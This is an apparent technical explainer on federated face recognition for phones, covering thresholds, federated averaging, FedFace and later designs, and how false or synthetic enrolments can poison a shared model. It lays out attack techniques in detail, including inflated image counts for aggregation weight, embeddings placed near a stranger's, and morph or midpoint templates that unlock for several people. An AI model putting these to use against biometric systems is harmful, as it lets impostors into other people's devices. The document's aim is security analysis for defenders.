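# Poisoned and synthetic enrolments in federated face recognition on phones and edge devices

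## How a phone recognises a face and how phones train a shared model

A phone recognises a face by comparing a new picture of it with a record made earlier, during enrolment. A neural network turns the pictures into a form that software can compare, and training on more varied pictures improves the network. Phones hold many such pictures, but their owners have good reason not to upload them. In federated learning, each phone trains a copy of the network on its own pictures and sends only the resulting changes to a central server, which merges the changes from many phones into one shared network.

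The same arrangement prevents anyone else from checking the pictures. If some enrolments are false (another person's face, a doctored photo, a face that belongs to nobody), the shared network can learn from them, and every phone that later downloads the network receives the changes. Researchers have mostly studied phone face recognition and attacks on federated learning separately.

### From picture to decision

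*50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2025) divides a recognition system into an enrolment phase, which stores a reference, and a recognition phase, which compares a new face with that reference. Both phases process the picture through much the same steps.

1. **Detection.** A network finds the face in the picture and draws a box around it.
2. **Alignment.** Software shifts, rotates and scales the face so that the eyes and mouth sit in standard positions.
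3. **Liveness check.** A separate test, also called presentation attack detection, looks for signs that the camera is seeing a photo, a screen or a mask and not a live person. Its exact place in the order varies between systems.
4. **Embedding.** A neural network, the feature extractor, turns the face into a list of numbers.
5. **Comparison.** At enrolment the phone stores the embedding, or several of them, as the template. At recognition it measures how close the new embedding lies to the template and accepts the face if the two are close enough.

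The embedding step matters most here because federated phones share the feature extractor. Apple has described how it trained the feature extractor in its Photos app, which groups pictures by person. Each person in the training set has an "anchor", a vector that represents the centre of that person's embeddings. Training moves each picture's embedding towards its own person's anchor and away from everyone else's, with an extra margin that forces different people further apart. Such a vector is more generally called a class embedding. Although it is used in training, whereas a template is used to recognise a face, a class embedding is in effect a template of a person, so sending one to a server is sensitive.

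The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings *a* and *b*:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

Cosine similarity runs from −1 to 1, and 1 means that the two vectors point in the same direction. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the template is (0.6, 0.8), and the extractor produces (0.8, 0.6) when the owner next looks at the phone. Both vectors have length 1, so the similarity is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96. A stranger's face produces (0.96, −0.28), which gives a similarity of 0.576 − 0.224 = 0.352. With a threshold of 0.5, the phone unlocks for the owner but not for the stranger.

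### Where to put the threshold

Real scores overlap. Owners look at their phones in the dark or with a new beard, and some strangers happen to look alike. Take ten invented comparisons of each kind:

- same person: 0.82, 0.78, 0.74, 0.71, 0.66, 0.63, 0.58, 0.52, 0.47, 0.39
- different people: 0.55, 0.44, 0.36, 0.31, 0.27, 0.22, 0.18, 0.12, 0.07, 0.02

| Threshold | False accepts | False rejects |
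|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 0.50 | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| 0.60 | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

Raising the threshold keeps out more strangers but also rejects the owner more often. No setting in the table removes both errors, and only a better feature extractor or better pictures would separate the owner's scores from strangers' scores.

Phone makers set very strict match thresholds. The Android compatibility rules, which manufacturers have to meet, require a false accept rate below 0.002%, or 1 in 50,000, and strongly recommend that the phone reject its owner less than 10% of the time. Apple's *About Face ID advanced technology* gives the chance of a random person unlocking someone else's iPhone as less than 1 in 1,000,000 when a single appearance is enrolled, but higher for twins, siblings who look alike and children under 13. The iPhone allows five failed attempts before it requires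 the passcode.

These figures cover strangers who make little effort to fool the phone. Android measures deliberate attempts separately, using the spoof and imposter acceptance rate, which may be as high as 7% even for the strongest of its three classes of biometric sensor. A very low false accept rate is therefore no evidence that a system resists an attacker, let alone one who tampered with the template beforehand.

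A strict threshold also reveals weaknesses that a lenient one hides. In a simulation of federated face recognition, Kim, Choi and Kwak (2024), in *Federated Learning for Face Recognition via Intra-subject Self-supervised Learning*, measured how often their system named the right person at different permitted rates of false matches. On one dataset, with 70% of the simulated phones taking part, the share fell from 89% at a false match rate of 10% to 51% at a rate of 0.1%. On a second dataset it fell from 98% to 87%. Their task was picking a person out of many, which is harder than unlocking one phone, so the percentages do not carry over to phone unlocking, but accuracy there also falls as the threshold tightens. Readers therefore need to know the false accept rate behind any accuracy figure for a face recogniser, poisoned or clean.

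### Enrolment, unlocking and template update

A phone handles its owner's face on three different occasions, and they carry different risks.

Enrolment happens once, or a few times. The phone captures the face, checks the image quality and stores a template. Before adding a face, Android requires the user to confirm an existing PIN, pattern or password, or to set a new one. This ties the face to someone who knows the credential, but does not show that the face belongs to the rightful owner.

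A phone may authenticate its user many times a day, and in the simplest design it reads the template each time without changing it. Apple says that the Secure Enclave, a protected processor inside the phone, encrypts and stores the template during enrolment and compares it with data from the sensor during matching.

People tend to overlook template update because it happens during ordinary use, without any visible step. Faces change, so the phone adds fresh embeddings to the template. Apple's *Facial matching security* describes two ways Face ID does this. After a successful match, the phone may keep the new embedding, if its quality is good enough, and use it for a limited number of further matches. If a face fails to match but scores above a second, lower threshold, and the user then enters the passcode straight away, the phone takes another capture and adds it to the enrolled data, even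 though the recogniser has just rejected the face. The phone discards this addition after a limited number of matches, or if the user stops matching against it.

None of this changes the feature extractor. A template update changes the data one phone stores about one face, while an update in federated learning changes how every phone turns faces into numbers. The literature uses both terms, and they are easy to confuse.

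### One round of federated averaging

The standard method for combining the work of many phones comes from a group at Google, McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, who called it federated averaging. Training proceeds in rounds. In each round:

1. The server picks a random fraction of the available phones, the clients, and sends them the current model.
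2. Each client trains that model on its own data, usually with several passes.
3. Each client returns the changed model, or just the change, together with the number of examples it trained on.
4. The server takes a weighted average of what comes back, and the average is the model for the next round.

Write $w_t$ for the model at the start of round $t$, $w_{t+1}^k$ for the model that client $k$ returns, $n_k$ for the number of images that client $k$ reports and $n$ for the total over the clients in the round. Then

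$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k = w_t + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\left(w_{t+1}^k - w_t\right)$$

The two forms are equal because the weights add up to 1. The second is more useful for security because the term in brackets is the client's update, the change it submits for the server to apply.

The weights are chosen so that, if each client took only one training step on all its data, the weighted average would equal one step on all the images pooled together, with every image counting once. This equality no longer holds when clients take several steps, and averaging their networks can then produce a poor model. McMahan and colleagues tested this by training two networks to read handwritten digits, each on different data. The average was worse than either network when the two started from different random values, but better than both when they started from the same values. Each federated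 round begins from a shared model, so it resembles the second case. The extra local training cut the number of communication rounds by a factor of 10 to 100.

The weights are also a weak point, because a phone can gain influence by overstating how many images it has. For example, three phones with 20, 30 and 50 images might propose changing one number in the model by +0.10, −0.20 and +0.04. The server applies 0.2 × 0.10 − 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.04 = −0.02. If the second phone reports 300 images instead of 30, its weight rises from 30% to 81%, and the server applies about −0.15, most of the −0.20 that phone proposed. In the algorithm that Kim, Choi and Kwak published for faces, each phone reports its own image count and the server uses that count unchanged. A real deployment could cap the count or weight all phones equally, so a finished product need not have this weakness.

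McMahan and colleagues, who invented federated learning, list clients that "send corrupted updates" among the practical issues that a deployed system must address, but place them outside the scope of their work. They also point out that the server does not need to identify which phone sent each update, which benefits privacy. Without that information, a poisoned update is harder to trace back to its source.

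Federated training is harder to apply to faces than to digits or typed text. A feature extractor learns by comparing different people's faces, and a phone that holds only its owner's face has no others to compare it with. In FedFace, one of several attempts to solve this, phones send class embeddings to the server. Kim, Choi and Kwak avoided sending them by having each phone compare its results with those of a network already trained on public pictures. They simulated 10,000 clients, each with one identity and 57 training images, over five rounds. The probability that a same-person comparison scored higher than a different-person one (0.5 is guessing) rose from 0.82 to 0.96 with a weak starting network and from 0.96 to 0.99 with a strong one.

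### Poisoned data, poisoned updates and synthetic faces

*Data poisoning* means corrupting what a system learns by giving it false or manipulated images, at enrolment or in training. The phone's software may work as intended and compute its update correctly, but the update still carries the damage from those images.

In *model poisoning*, an attacker directly manipulates the update that a client sends to the server. The attacker must control what the client sends but needs no false images. Perfect checks on every enrolment image would therefore stop data poisoning but not model poisoning, unless the server can also verify that the update came from training on those images. An attacker who controls the phone can carry out both kinds of poisoning.

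A *synthetic enrolment* is made from computer-generated or computer-altered images instead of a live capture of one real person. The term describes where the images came from, not anyone's intent, and synthetic faces have many harmless uses. When face masks became common during the COVID-19 pandemic, Apple drew artificial masks onto its training pictures so that the Photos recogniser would learn to rely on the rest of the face. Kim, Jain and Liu discuss synthetic data as a way to make up for scarce training pictures and to ease privacy concerns. DigiFace-1M, one of the two datasets in Kim, Choi and Kwak's simulation, consists of rendered faces of people who do not exist. A tester might enrol such faces in a trial system to avoid handling real people's biometrics.

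In a security document, "synthetic" can refer to an attack. Android's *Measure biometric unlock security* counts a face or fingerprint system as secure only if an attacker who has taken over the operating system still cannot "inject synthetic data into the pipeline" to influence the decision. Synthetic data and poisoned data overlap only partly. An ordinary, unedited photo of the wrong person, enrolled under the owner's name, is poisoned but not synthetic, so a detector for computer-generated faces would pass it.

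### What phones on sale do with face data

Both large phone platforms keep the unlocking template on the device. Apple says that Face ID data never leaves the phone, is not backed up and is available only to the Secure Enclave. Google says in *Unlock your Pixel device with your face* that the face model, its name for the template, stays on the Pixel phone and is not shared with Google's other services or apps. For Android phones in general, Android's *Biometrics* directs manufacturers to carry out enrolment and recognition in an isolated environment, to encrypt templates with a device-specific key and to sign them so that a copied template will not work on another phone.

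Apple's and Google's face templates both change over time. Apple sets out the two routes described above. Google says that Face Unlock uses face images to update the face model, but does not give the conditions for an update.

There is no public evidence that Apple or Google uses federated learning to train the face recogniser behind phone unlocking. Based on what it has published, Apple appears to train centrally. It developed the Face ID matching networks with over a billion images, including infrared and depth images from studies whose participants gave consent. Google has published much less. When the Pixel 11 gained better face unlocking in low light, 9to5Google noted that the company gave little detail on how, as with an earlier upgrade. Federated training at Google therefore can't be ruled out, though nothing suggests it.

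Apple's Photos app recognises people on the device, and Apple trained it partly on pictures from paid participants around the world. Unlike Face ID data, which stays on one device, the names and faces that a user tags in Photos also appear on that user's other iCloud devices, according to Apple.

Google and Apple both use federated learning for other things. Google trains models for its Gboard keyboard this way by default, while the phone is charging, on Wi-Fi and not in use, according to its *Learn how Gboard gets better*. Apple says it builds systems around a private form of the technique. The deployed system closest to federated face recognition seems to be one Google runs on smart-home cameras. Google's *Your data stays private while Assistant's activation technologies improve* describes federated learning from images that the cameras store for up to 63 days, used to detect gestures,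 gaze and lip movement. The setting is off by default. Google does not mention using it to train Face Match, which recognises individual users on the same kind of device, but it shows that a company can offer a product that runs federated training on camera images from people's homes.

As far as the public record shows, federated identity recognition exists only in proposals and experiments. Banking is one possible use. Kim, Choi and Kwak, who work at the South Korean bank KakaoBank, cite the protection of financial transactions on smartphones as a reason for their research, but they report a simulation, not a live service. *A Survey on Federated Learning in Human Sensing* (2025) includes work on attacks against face recognition in smart homes and on federated training of the liveness check. In *Federated Learning for Secure and Privacy-Preserving Facial Recognition*, Muhammed, Marcos and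 Gonçalves (2026) add personal media clouds and industrial sites with limited computing resources. Door access is another natural use because smart doorbells already recognise faces, but that alone doesn't show that they use federated training. Muhammed and colleagues declined to rank the methods they reviewed because the field has no standard benchmark and each system runs under different conditions.

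A bank or lock maker that built such a system could not reuse the phone's own face unlock. Apple tells apps only whether a match succeeded and gives them no access to the face data. Android bars unencrypted embeddings from leaving the protected environment on phones in its two stronger classes. Apple also discards each Face ID image as soon as it has computed the embedding, and Google does not store the images behind a Pixel face model, so no enrolment pictures remain for later training rounds. These rules suggest that a federated face app would have to take its own pictures with the ordinary camera and keep them. For built-in enrolment on phones in the two stronger classes, Android requires that software outside the protected environment be unable to alter the camera frames. The app's own pictures would lack that protection.

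## Tracing how enrolment images reach the shared model

An app that trains its own face recogniser across phones starts with a set of pictures on each phone. Whoever secures the app needs to know every route by which those pictures can affect other people's phones. *FedFace* (Aggarwal, Zhou and Jain, 2021) describes one such design in enough detail to trace its two routes. Each phone's training changes the shared feature extractor, and each phone's class embedding affects where the server places other people's class embeddings. *FedFace* assumes that each phone has enrolled only its owner, as is usual in phone unlocking.

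### One round of FedFace

Before federated training begins, the server sends the phones a feature extractor that it has already trained on public pictures.

1. **Starting vector.** In the first round only, each phone runs its owner's pictures through the extractor, averages the embeddings and scales the average to length 1. This vector is the owner's class embedding.
2. **Local training.** The phone adjusts the extractor and the class embedding together, so that the owner's pictures land closer to the class embedding.
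3. **Upload.** The phone sends both back to the server, which also needs to know how many pictures the phone trained on.
4. **Averaging.** The server averages the extractors, weighting each phone by its number of pictures. It does not average the class embeddings. It stacks them in a table with one row per phone.
5. **Spreadout.** The server pushes apart any rows that lie too close together.
6. **Return.** Each phone receives the new extractor and its own row, but nobody else's.

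Starting from the average keeps the class embedding in a region where the extractor already places faces. A random starting vector might lie far outside that region, and pulling pictures towards it would damage what the extractor had learned. In practice, the final accuracy was almost the same, but training took 200 rounds from the average and 450 from random vectors.

The rule for local training is short. For a picture $x$ with embedding $f(x)$, and a class embedding $w$, both of length 1, the phone tries to reduce

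$$\ell(x) = \max\left(0,\; 0.9 - w \cdot f(x)\right)^2$$

The product $w \cdot f(x)$ is the cosine similarity. An image that scores 0.9 or more has zero loss, so it does not affect training. Below 0.9, the gradient reaching the extractor grows roughly in proportion to the shortfall.

This matters for poisoning because a picture of the wrong person usually has a large shortfall. Suppose a phone holds 19 pictures of its owner that each score 0.85, and one picture of somebody else that scores 0.2. The genuine pictures have shortfalls of 0.05 each, or 0.95 in total, and the false one has a shortfall of 0.7. The false picture makes up 5% of the set but supplies about 42% of the pull. These numbers are invented, and a real extractor will respond more to some pictures than to others, but the formula does give more weight to pictures that fit worse.

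### Why the server pushes identities apart

The local rule only pulls each picture towards its own person's class embedding. Ordinary face training also pushes the picture away from other people's class embeddings, but a FedFace phone receives none of those. Training can therefore produce a useless extractor that gives every face the same vector. Every picture then matches its class embedding perfectly, and the loss falls to zero on every phone.

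Yu, Rawat and colleagues (2020) analysed this collapse in *Federated Learning with Only Positive Labels* and devised the remedy that FedFace borrows. Their method, Federated Averaging with Spreadout (FedAwS), adds the server's pushing step to federated averaging. They tested it on pictures of objects. With pulling alone, a small network scored 10.7% on a set with ten classes and a larger one scored 1.0% on a set with 100 classes, about the same as guessing. Adding spreadout raised the scores to 86.3% and 67.9%, close to the 88.4% and 68.0% from ordinary training with every class available.

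In the spreadout step, the server reduces a penalty that it adds up over all pairs of class embeddings:

$$\sum_{c}\sum_{c' \neq c} \max\left(0,\; v - d(w_c, w_{c'})\right)^2$$

Here $d$ is the distance between two class embeddings and $v$ is the server's target margin between them. Suppose the distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity and the margin is 1. Two people whose vectors have a similarity of 0.7 are then 0.3 apart, so their term is (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49. Two vectors at right angles are already 1 apart, so they add nothing.

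Face recognition needs this spreadout step as much as object recognition does. When Aggarwal and colleagues removed it, the true accept rate on IJB-A, a standard face test set, was 34.16% at a false accept rate of 0.1%, compared with 83.79% when they included it. Testers using this measure adjust the threshold to reach the chosen false accept rate, so a collapse shows up as rejections of genuine users. A phone's threshold stays where the developer set it. A collapse would raise strangers' scores along with everyone else's, and the phone would begin to accept strangers.

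Yu and colleagues also proved an upper limit on the error rate. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average distance between a picture and its own class embedding, and $\rho$ the smallest distance between any two class embeddings. A picture can be nearer to a wrong class embedding only if it is at least $\rho/2$ from its own, which is true of at most a fraction $2\varepsilon/\rho$ of pictures. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.8$, the limit is 25%. But $\rho$ depends on the closest pair of class embeddings across all the phones. If one phone submits a vector only 0.2 from somebody else's, the limit rises to 100%, which guarantees nothing, at least until the server has pushed the pair apart.

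That push is the second route by which one phone can affect another. The server needs only the class embeddings to carry it out, not any pictures. If a phone submits a vector close to a stranger's, the server moves the stranger's vector too. In the next round, the stranger's phone receives the moved vector and trains the extractor to bring the stranger's genuine pictures towards it. The algorithm allows this attack, but neither team tested it, and the size of its effect is unknown.

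### What FedFace gained

Aggarwal and colleagues took 10,000 people from the face dataset CASIA-WebFace. They trained the starting extractor on 9,000 of them and simulated a phone for each of the other 1,000, holding all of that person's pictures. Federated training raised the true accept rate on IJB-A, at a false accept rate of 0.1%, from 81.43% to 83.79%. Training on the same pictures in one place raised it to 84.18%, so federated training achieved most of that gain. On the related IJB-C set, the true accept rate rose from 84.78% to 88.21% with federated training.

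Later teams could not get similar gains from FedFace in their own set-ups. Liu, Wang and colleagues rebuilt the method for *FedFR* (2021) and ran it with 100 clients, where it did worse than the starting extractor whether each client held 40 people or one. *AdaFedFR* (2024) reports a run with 20 clients of 100 people each. On IJB-C, at a stricter false accept rate of 0.01%, true accepts fell from 78.42% to 74.39% with FedFace and to 73.15% with plain federated averaging. When Kim and colleagues tried FedFace on the rendered faces of DigiFace-1M, it did no better than guessing with any of four starting networks.

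All three comparisons come from teams promoting rival designs and use different data and settings from the original, so they do not show that the 2021 figures are wrong. However, they demonstrate that federated training can ruin a face recogniser even without an attack. A drop in accuracy after a training run is therefore weak evidence of poisoning, and a defender needs to know how much accuracy varies across clean runs before treating a drop as a sign of attack.

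### What the server cannot check

A FedFace server receives an extractor, a class embedding and an image count from each phone. It can compute how far each embedding lies from the others, but it cannot verify that an embedding came from a real face or that the face belongs to the phone's owner.

In FedFace, only one phone holds data for each identity, so if that phone enrolled the wrong face, no other phone's data would contradict it. In many other federated tasks, different clients hold examples of the same thing. Thousands of keyboards record the same common words, for instance, so one phone's odd version can be compared with many others.

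Training does not use names either, and this affects which false enrolments matter to other users. If all the pictures on a phone show one person who is not the owner, that phone will unlock for the wrong face, but the shared extractor only receives one more consistent identity. A consistent set of generated pictures of one invented face has the same effect on the extractor, although poor fakes might train it to rely on the wrong details.

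A phone that holds pictures of two different people under one class embedding is more harmful to other users, because it trains the extractor to produce similar embeddings for different faces. An attacker could set this up deliberately, and a family sharing a tablet could do it by accident. *CL-FedFR*, a later federated design, makes the related criticism that FedFace considered only one person per device, while real devices often hold images of several.

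The reverse error occurs when one person enrols on two phones, such as a work phone and a private one. The server then holds two nearly identical vectors and pushes them apart, so the two phones train the extractor to separate pictures of the same face. These effects on faces are inferred from the algorithm, but Yu and colleagues measured something similar on Amazon product descriptions, where a product can belong to several categories. The top prediction was right 26.3% of the time when the server pushed each category away from its 10 nearest neighbours, and 92.1% of the time when it used the 100 nearest. They attributed the low figure to pushing apart categories that belonged together. *Federated Learning with Only Positive Labels by Exploring Label Correlations* (2024) similarly criticises spreadout for separating all classes in the same way, even closely related ones.

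Niu and Deng (2022), in *Federated Learning for Face Recognition with Gradient Correction*, suggest a fix for people who appear on several clients. The server averages each such person's vectors, then pushes the average away only from the vectors of clients that don't hold that person. The server therefore has to know which clients hold the same person, which a private system tries to hide. An attacker could also abuse the fix by claiming to be someone who already has a phone in the system.

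Honest phones also differ in the faces they enrol, their cameras and the lighting. *AdaptPFL*, a 2025 design for recognising palmprints, is meant to separate the features that identify a person from those caused by lighting and the device, because variation in lighting and devices reduces accuracy in federated training. Face recognition on phones probably has the same problem. A server that discards unusual updates may therefore exclude honest people whose faces or cameras are uncommon among its users.

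### How much influence an image count buys

The image count is the easiest of the three items to falsify, and the three-phone example in the previous section showed what a false one can do. With 1,000 phones and 20 pictures on each, every phone has 20 out of 20,000, or 0.1% of the weight. If one phone reports 2,000 pictures, its weight becomes

$$\frac{2000}{999 \times 20 + 2000} = \frac{2000}{21980} \approx 9.1\%$$

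The false count multiplies the phone's influence by about 91. In a round with 100 of the phones, the same false count raises the phone's weight from 1% to just over 50%. The weight multiplies whatever change the phone submits, so an attacker can gain more influence by also enlarging the change, a tactic known as model replacement.

A cap of 50 pictures per phone would limit any one of the 1,000 phones to about 0.25% of the weight. The algorithm that Yu and colleagues published goes further and gives every phone the same weight. Neither rule helps against sybil attacks, since an attacker who runs many fake phones gets an equal share of the weight for each one.

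Ignoring the counts may also waste good data. Niu and Deng divided their training set among 36 clients, once evenly and once unevenly. Accuracy on LFW, an older face test, was 98.40% with the even split and 98.80% with the uneven one, and they attributed the gain to the clients with larger sets. The case for trusting large counts from phones still looks weak, because the gain is small and a client with thousands of people's pictures is very different from a phone with a few extra selfies of its owner.

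Bai, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Federated Face Recognition*, did not use counts. Their design is also called FedFace, but it links a few organisations with large collections, not single-owner phones. The server tries random sets of weights, tests each resulting extractor on private validation pictures and moves towards the weights that score best. With only three participants, a full search at one point in training took over an hour on four GPUs, so they used only a few random tries at a time. Searching this way over thousands of phones would be impractical, though a server could use similar tests to compare groups of phones.

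Muhammed and colleagues describe a 2025 framework, tested partly on faces, that weights clients by their loss and uncertainty as well as their data volume. If the clients calculate those figures, the server still relies on what they report about themselves.

### What later designs send

Most designs after FedFace tried to reveal less about each person. Niu and Deng warn that someone who obtains a class embedding can synthesise a detailed picture of that person's face. *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models* (2026) describes an attack that produces realistic, high-resolution faces from embeddings, even partial or protected ones.

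In Niu and Deng's design, FedGC, each client sends its class embeddings to the server, which pushes apart similar embeddings from different clients. Niu and Deng describe the embeddings as private, but they are private only from other clients. In their tests, each client held images of many people and could separate those people by itself, so the server only had to separate people held by different clients. This server step raised accuracy on LFW from 94.77% to 98.40%.

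Liu and colleagues' design, FedFR, keeps the owner's class embedding on the phone. The server sends the phone public pictures to stand in for the other people missing from its local data. To save work, the phone uses only the public pictures whose similarity to a local one is above 0.4. This cut the public data in use about tenfold and reduced accuracy by 0.2%. The phone then returns the extractor and its revised class embeddings for the public people. With 40 clients of 100 people each, the true accept rate on IJB-C at a false accept rate of 0.01% rose from 84.58% to 85.21%.

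Sending pictures to phones uses a lot of data. In *AdaFedFR*'s comparison, FedFR sent each client 600,000 pictures of 6,000 people in every round. *AdaFedFR* replaces the pictures with one average embedding per public person, which the server recalculates each round with the current extractor. If each embedding has 512 numbers of four bytes, as a FedFace embedding might, the full set takes about 12 megabytes. A training round took 39 minutes, compared with 194 for FedFR, and accuracy was slightly higher. The phone uploads only the extractor, after adding random noise for privacy.

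FedFS, Kim and colleagues' design, sends phones only the fixed public network mentioned in the previous section, without any public pictures or embeddings. In *FedFV*, the server sends each phone stand-ins for other people's class embeddings so the phone can move its owner's vector away from them. PrivacyFace and IPFed disguise identity information before sharing it.

| Design | What each client sends | What the server adds to the extractor it sends | What the server can inspect about enrolled people |
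|---|---|---|---|
| FedFace, Aggarwal and colleagues | Extractor and owner's class embedding | Owner's class embedding after spreadout | How close each owner's vector lies to every other |
| FedGC, Niu and Deng | Extractor and class embeddings of everyone on the client | The same class embeddings after correction | How close all enrolled people's vectors lie |
| FedFR, Liu and colleagues | Extractor and revised class embeddings of public people | Public pictures and their class embeddings | No vectors for enrolled people |
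| *AdaFedFR* | Extractor with added noise | Average embeddings of public people | No vectors for enrolled people |
| FedFS, Kim and colleagues | Extractor | A fixed public network, sent once | No vectors for enrolled people |

All five designs weight clients by their number of images, so each server needs that figure as well.

The last three designs protect owners better and leave the server with less evidence. A FedFace server could detect that two phones had enrolled nearly the same face, or that a new phone's vector was suspiciously close to an existing user's, but a FedFR server could not. False pictures still affect the shared extractor in all five designs, because the phone trains on them before it sends anything.

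If the server receives each phone's extractor separately, it can still run that extractor on public pictures and see whether the results look normal. In FedFR, every client also returns its own version of the same 6,000 public class embeddings. The server has the pictures behind them, so it could spot a client that distorted them badly. Liu and colleagues do not propose this as a defence, and an attacker could evade this check by returning the embeddings unchanged.

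### Old templates and a new extractor

When phones install a new extractor after a training run, their stored templates still come from the old one. Comparing those templates with the new extractor's output can give badly wrong results, even if the new extractor itself works well.

The two-number example from the previous section shows why. The template was (0.6, 0.8), the owner's next picture gave (0.8, 0.6) and a stranger's gave (0.96, −0.28), with a threshold of 0.5. Suppose the new extractor turns every embedding a quarter-turn anticlockwise. The distances between embeddings stay the same, so the new extractor is as accurate as the old one. The owner's new picture gives (−0.6, 0.8) and the stranger's gives (0.28, 0.96).

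| Extractor for new pictures | Template | Owner's score | Stranger's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 0.96 | 0.352 |
| New | Recomputed with the new extractor | 0.96 | 0.352 |
| New | Old | 0.28 | 0.936 |

In the last row the phone rejects its owner and unlocks for the stranger, though nobody has attacked anything.

Federated training usually changes the extractor far less than this, because every round begins from the current version. Small changes still matter near the threshold. A score of 0.52 corresponds to an angle of about 59 degrees between the template and the picture's embedding. If the new extractor moves the embedding 10 degrees further away, the score drops to 0.36 and the phone rejects its owner. A 10-degree shift towards the template could raise a stranger's score from 0.44 to 0.59 and let them in.

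Aggarwal and colleagues chose a small learning rate, 0.001, to keep training close to the original embedding space. This should help old templates stay usable, but they did not test whether it does. Their benchmarks use the same extractor for both embeddings in each comparison, as face recognition tests normally do. The published gains therefore apply only to phones that have recomputed their templates.

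Several later designs add a term that discourages the phone's extractor from drifting. FedFR and *AdaFedFR* measure drift against the current shared extractor, which changes each round, so small movements can add up over a long run. The public network in FedFS stays fixed, which might keep successive versions of the extractor more compatible. Kim and colleagues introduced the network for a different purpose, so this benefit is an inference from the design.

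The safe course is to recompute every template when the extractor changes. How a phone does so affects its exposure to false enrolments:

- **From stored enrolment pictures.** The phone runs them through the new extractor, and the owner notices nothing. The app has to keep sensitive pictures for as long as it plans to update, and a false picture from the first enrolment goes into every later template.
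- **From a new enrolment.** The app can discard the old pictures, and a careful new capture can remove an old false enrolment. It also gives an attacker who knows the PIN another chance to enrol. Phones that discard their pictures after enrolment, as Apple does with Face ID, would have no other way to recompute the template from the original face.
- **During ordinary unlocking.** The phone keeps both extractors for a while. When the old one accepts a face, the phone uses the same picture to build a new template. This is convenient, but anyone whom the old template wrongly accepts can end up in the new one.

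With FedFace, it would be safer for a phone to calculate its new template from its own pictures with the new extractor than to use the owner's class embedding, which changes along with the extractor. The server moves that embedding during spreadout, partly in response to other people's phones, so using it as the template would give outsiders direct influence over what unlocks the device. Other phones would still affect a template calculated from the pictures, but indirectly, through the extractor.

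A new extractor can raise or lower scores overall, so a threshold that allowed one false accept in 50,000 with the old version may allow more with the new one. The developer has to measure the false accept rate again before release. Each phone should also record which version of the extractor produced its template, and refuse to compare that template with a picture that a different version processed.

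## Estimating what a bad enrolment can do to one template

A false enrolment can admit the wrong person even when the feature extractor works well. In the crudest case, an attacker enrols their own face under someone else's name, and the phone then compares new faces with the wrong record. The rightful person no longer matches, so the fraud may soon be discovered. Subtler attacks produce a template that matches both the rightful person and someone else.

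### How one template can match several people

Andrews, Tanay and Griffin (2019), in *Multiple-Identity Image Attacks Against Face-based Identity Verification*, measured the angles between embeddings from three face recognisers. Pictures of different people were close to 90 degrees apart, and pictures of the same person were about 40 to 60 degrees apart. Different people are close to 90 degrees apart because two random directions in a 128-dimensional space are 90 degrees apart, give or take about 5, and training spreads faces out almost as evenly as random directions. The angle between pictures of the same person is large because the pictures differ in lighting, expression, hair and age.

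A threshold has to allow for those differences. The threshold of 0.5 in the earlier examples corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. A template halfway between two people is only 45 degrees from each, so both would pass.

The same arithmetic works for larger groups. Take $k$ people whose embeddings $e_1, \dots, e_k$ have length 1 and are all perpendicular to each other. Their sum has length $\sqrt{k}$, so the normalised mean $m$ and its similarity to each person are

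$$m = \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e_i, \qquad m \cdot e_i = \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}$$

| People sharing the template | Similarity to each | Angle to each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 45° |
| 3 | 0.58 | 55° |
| 4 | 0.50 | 60° |
| 9 | 0.33 | 71° |

If $k$ people have embeddings perpendicular to one another, no single template can have a similarity above $1/\sqrt{k}$ to all of them, because the squares of its similarities add up to at most 1. At a threshold of $t$, one template can therefore match at most $1/t^2$ such people, which is 4 at a threshold of 0.5, 8 at 0.35 and 17 at 0.24. To stop a template from matching even two of them, the threshold would have to exceed 0.71, and the phone would then reject its owner whenever a new picture's embedding was more than 45 degrees from the template.

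A system can meet a strict false accept rate with a lenient angle threshold. The rate measures how often random strangers fall inside the threshold, and this can be rare even at a lenient angle if the extractor keeps strangers close to 90 degrees apart. To judge the risk of shared templates, an assessor needs the similarity threshold or a direct test of how midpoint templates score.

Real faces depart from the formula in two ways. Resemblance helps the attacker. If every pair in the group has a similarity of $s$ instead of zero, each person's similarity to the mean becomes

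$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + (k-1)s}{k}}$$

With $s = 0.2$, four people each score 0.63, where four perpendicular ones would score 0.50.

Changes in appearance make the attack less likely to succeed, because the phone compares the template with new pictures rather than the ones used to build it. If a new picture of one person lies 40 degrees from the old one, in a direction unrelated to the other person, its similarity to the midpoint is cos 40° × cos 45° = 0.54, which passes a threshold of 0.5. At 50 degrees the similarity is 0.45, which fails, although the same picture would have scored 0.64 against a template built from that person's old picture alone. Sharing a template therefore makes it less reliable for its owner, and a run of low scores straight after enrolment may be a warning sign.

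The limit of $1/t^2$ applies to a template with one embedding. If a phone stores several embeddings and accepts any face close to one of them, each embedding could represent a different person.

### Pictures that combine two people

Andrews and colleagues first calculated how often a perfect midpoint would work, without making a picture that produced it. They counted an attack as successful only if new pictures of both people matched. About 95% of attacks succeeded with uniform, front-facing photographs from the Color FERET collection, and about 40% with varied pictures from the web. The rate for phone unlocking is probably somewhere between, since users face the camera but their lighting and hair change.

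The team then used three methods to obtain actual images for 10,000 random pairs drawn from 993 people in Color FERET. The first blends two photographs into a morph. The second uses a neural network to generate a face that fits the midpoint embedding. The third searches 2.8 million real photographs for the one closest to both people. The ranges below cover the three recognisers.

| Source of the shared image | Success at a false accept rate of 0.1% | Success at 0.001% |
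|---|---|---|
| Morph of two photographs | 37–66% | 4–20% |
| Face drawn from the midpoint embedding | 54–77% | 4–11% |
| Closest real photograph | 1–9% | 0% |

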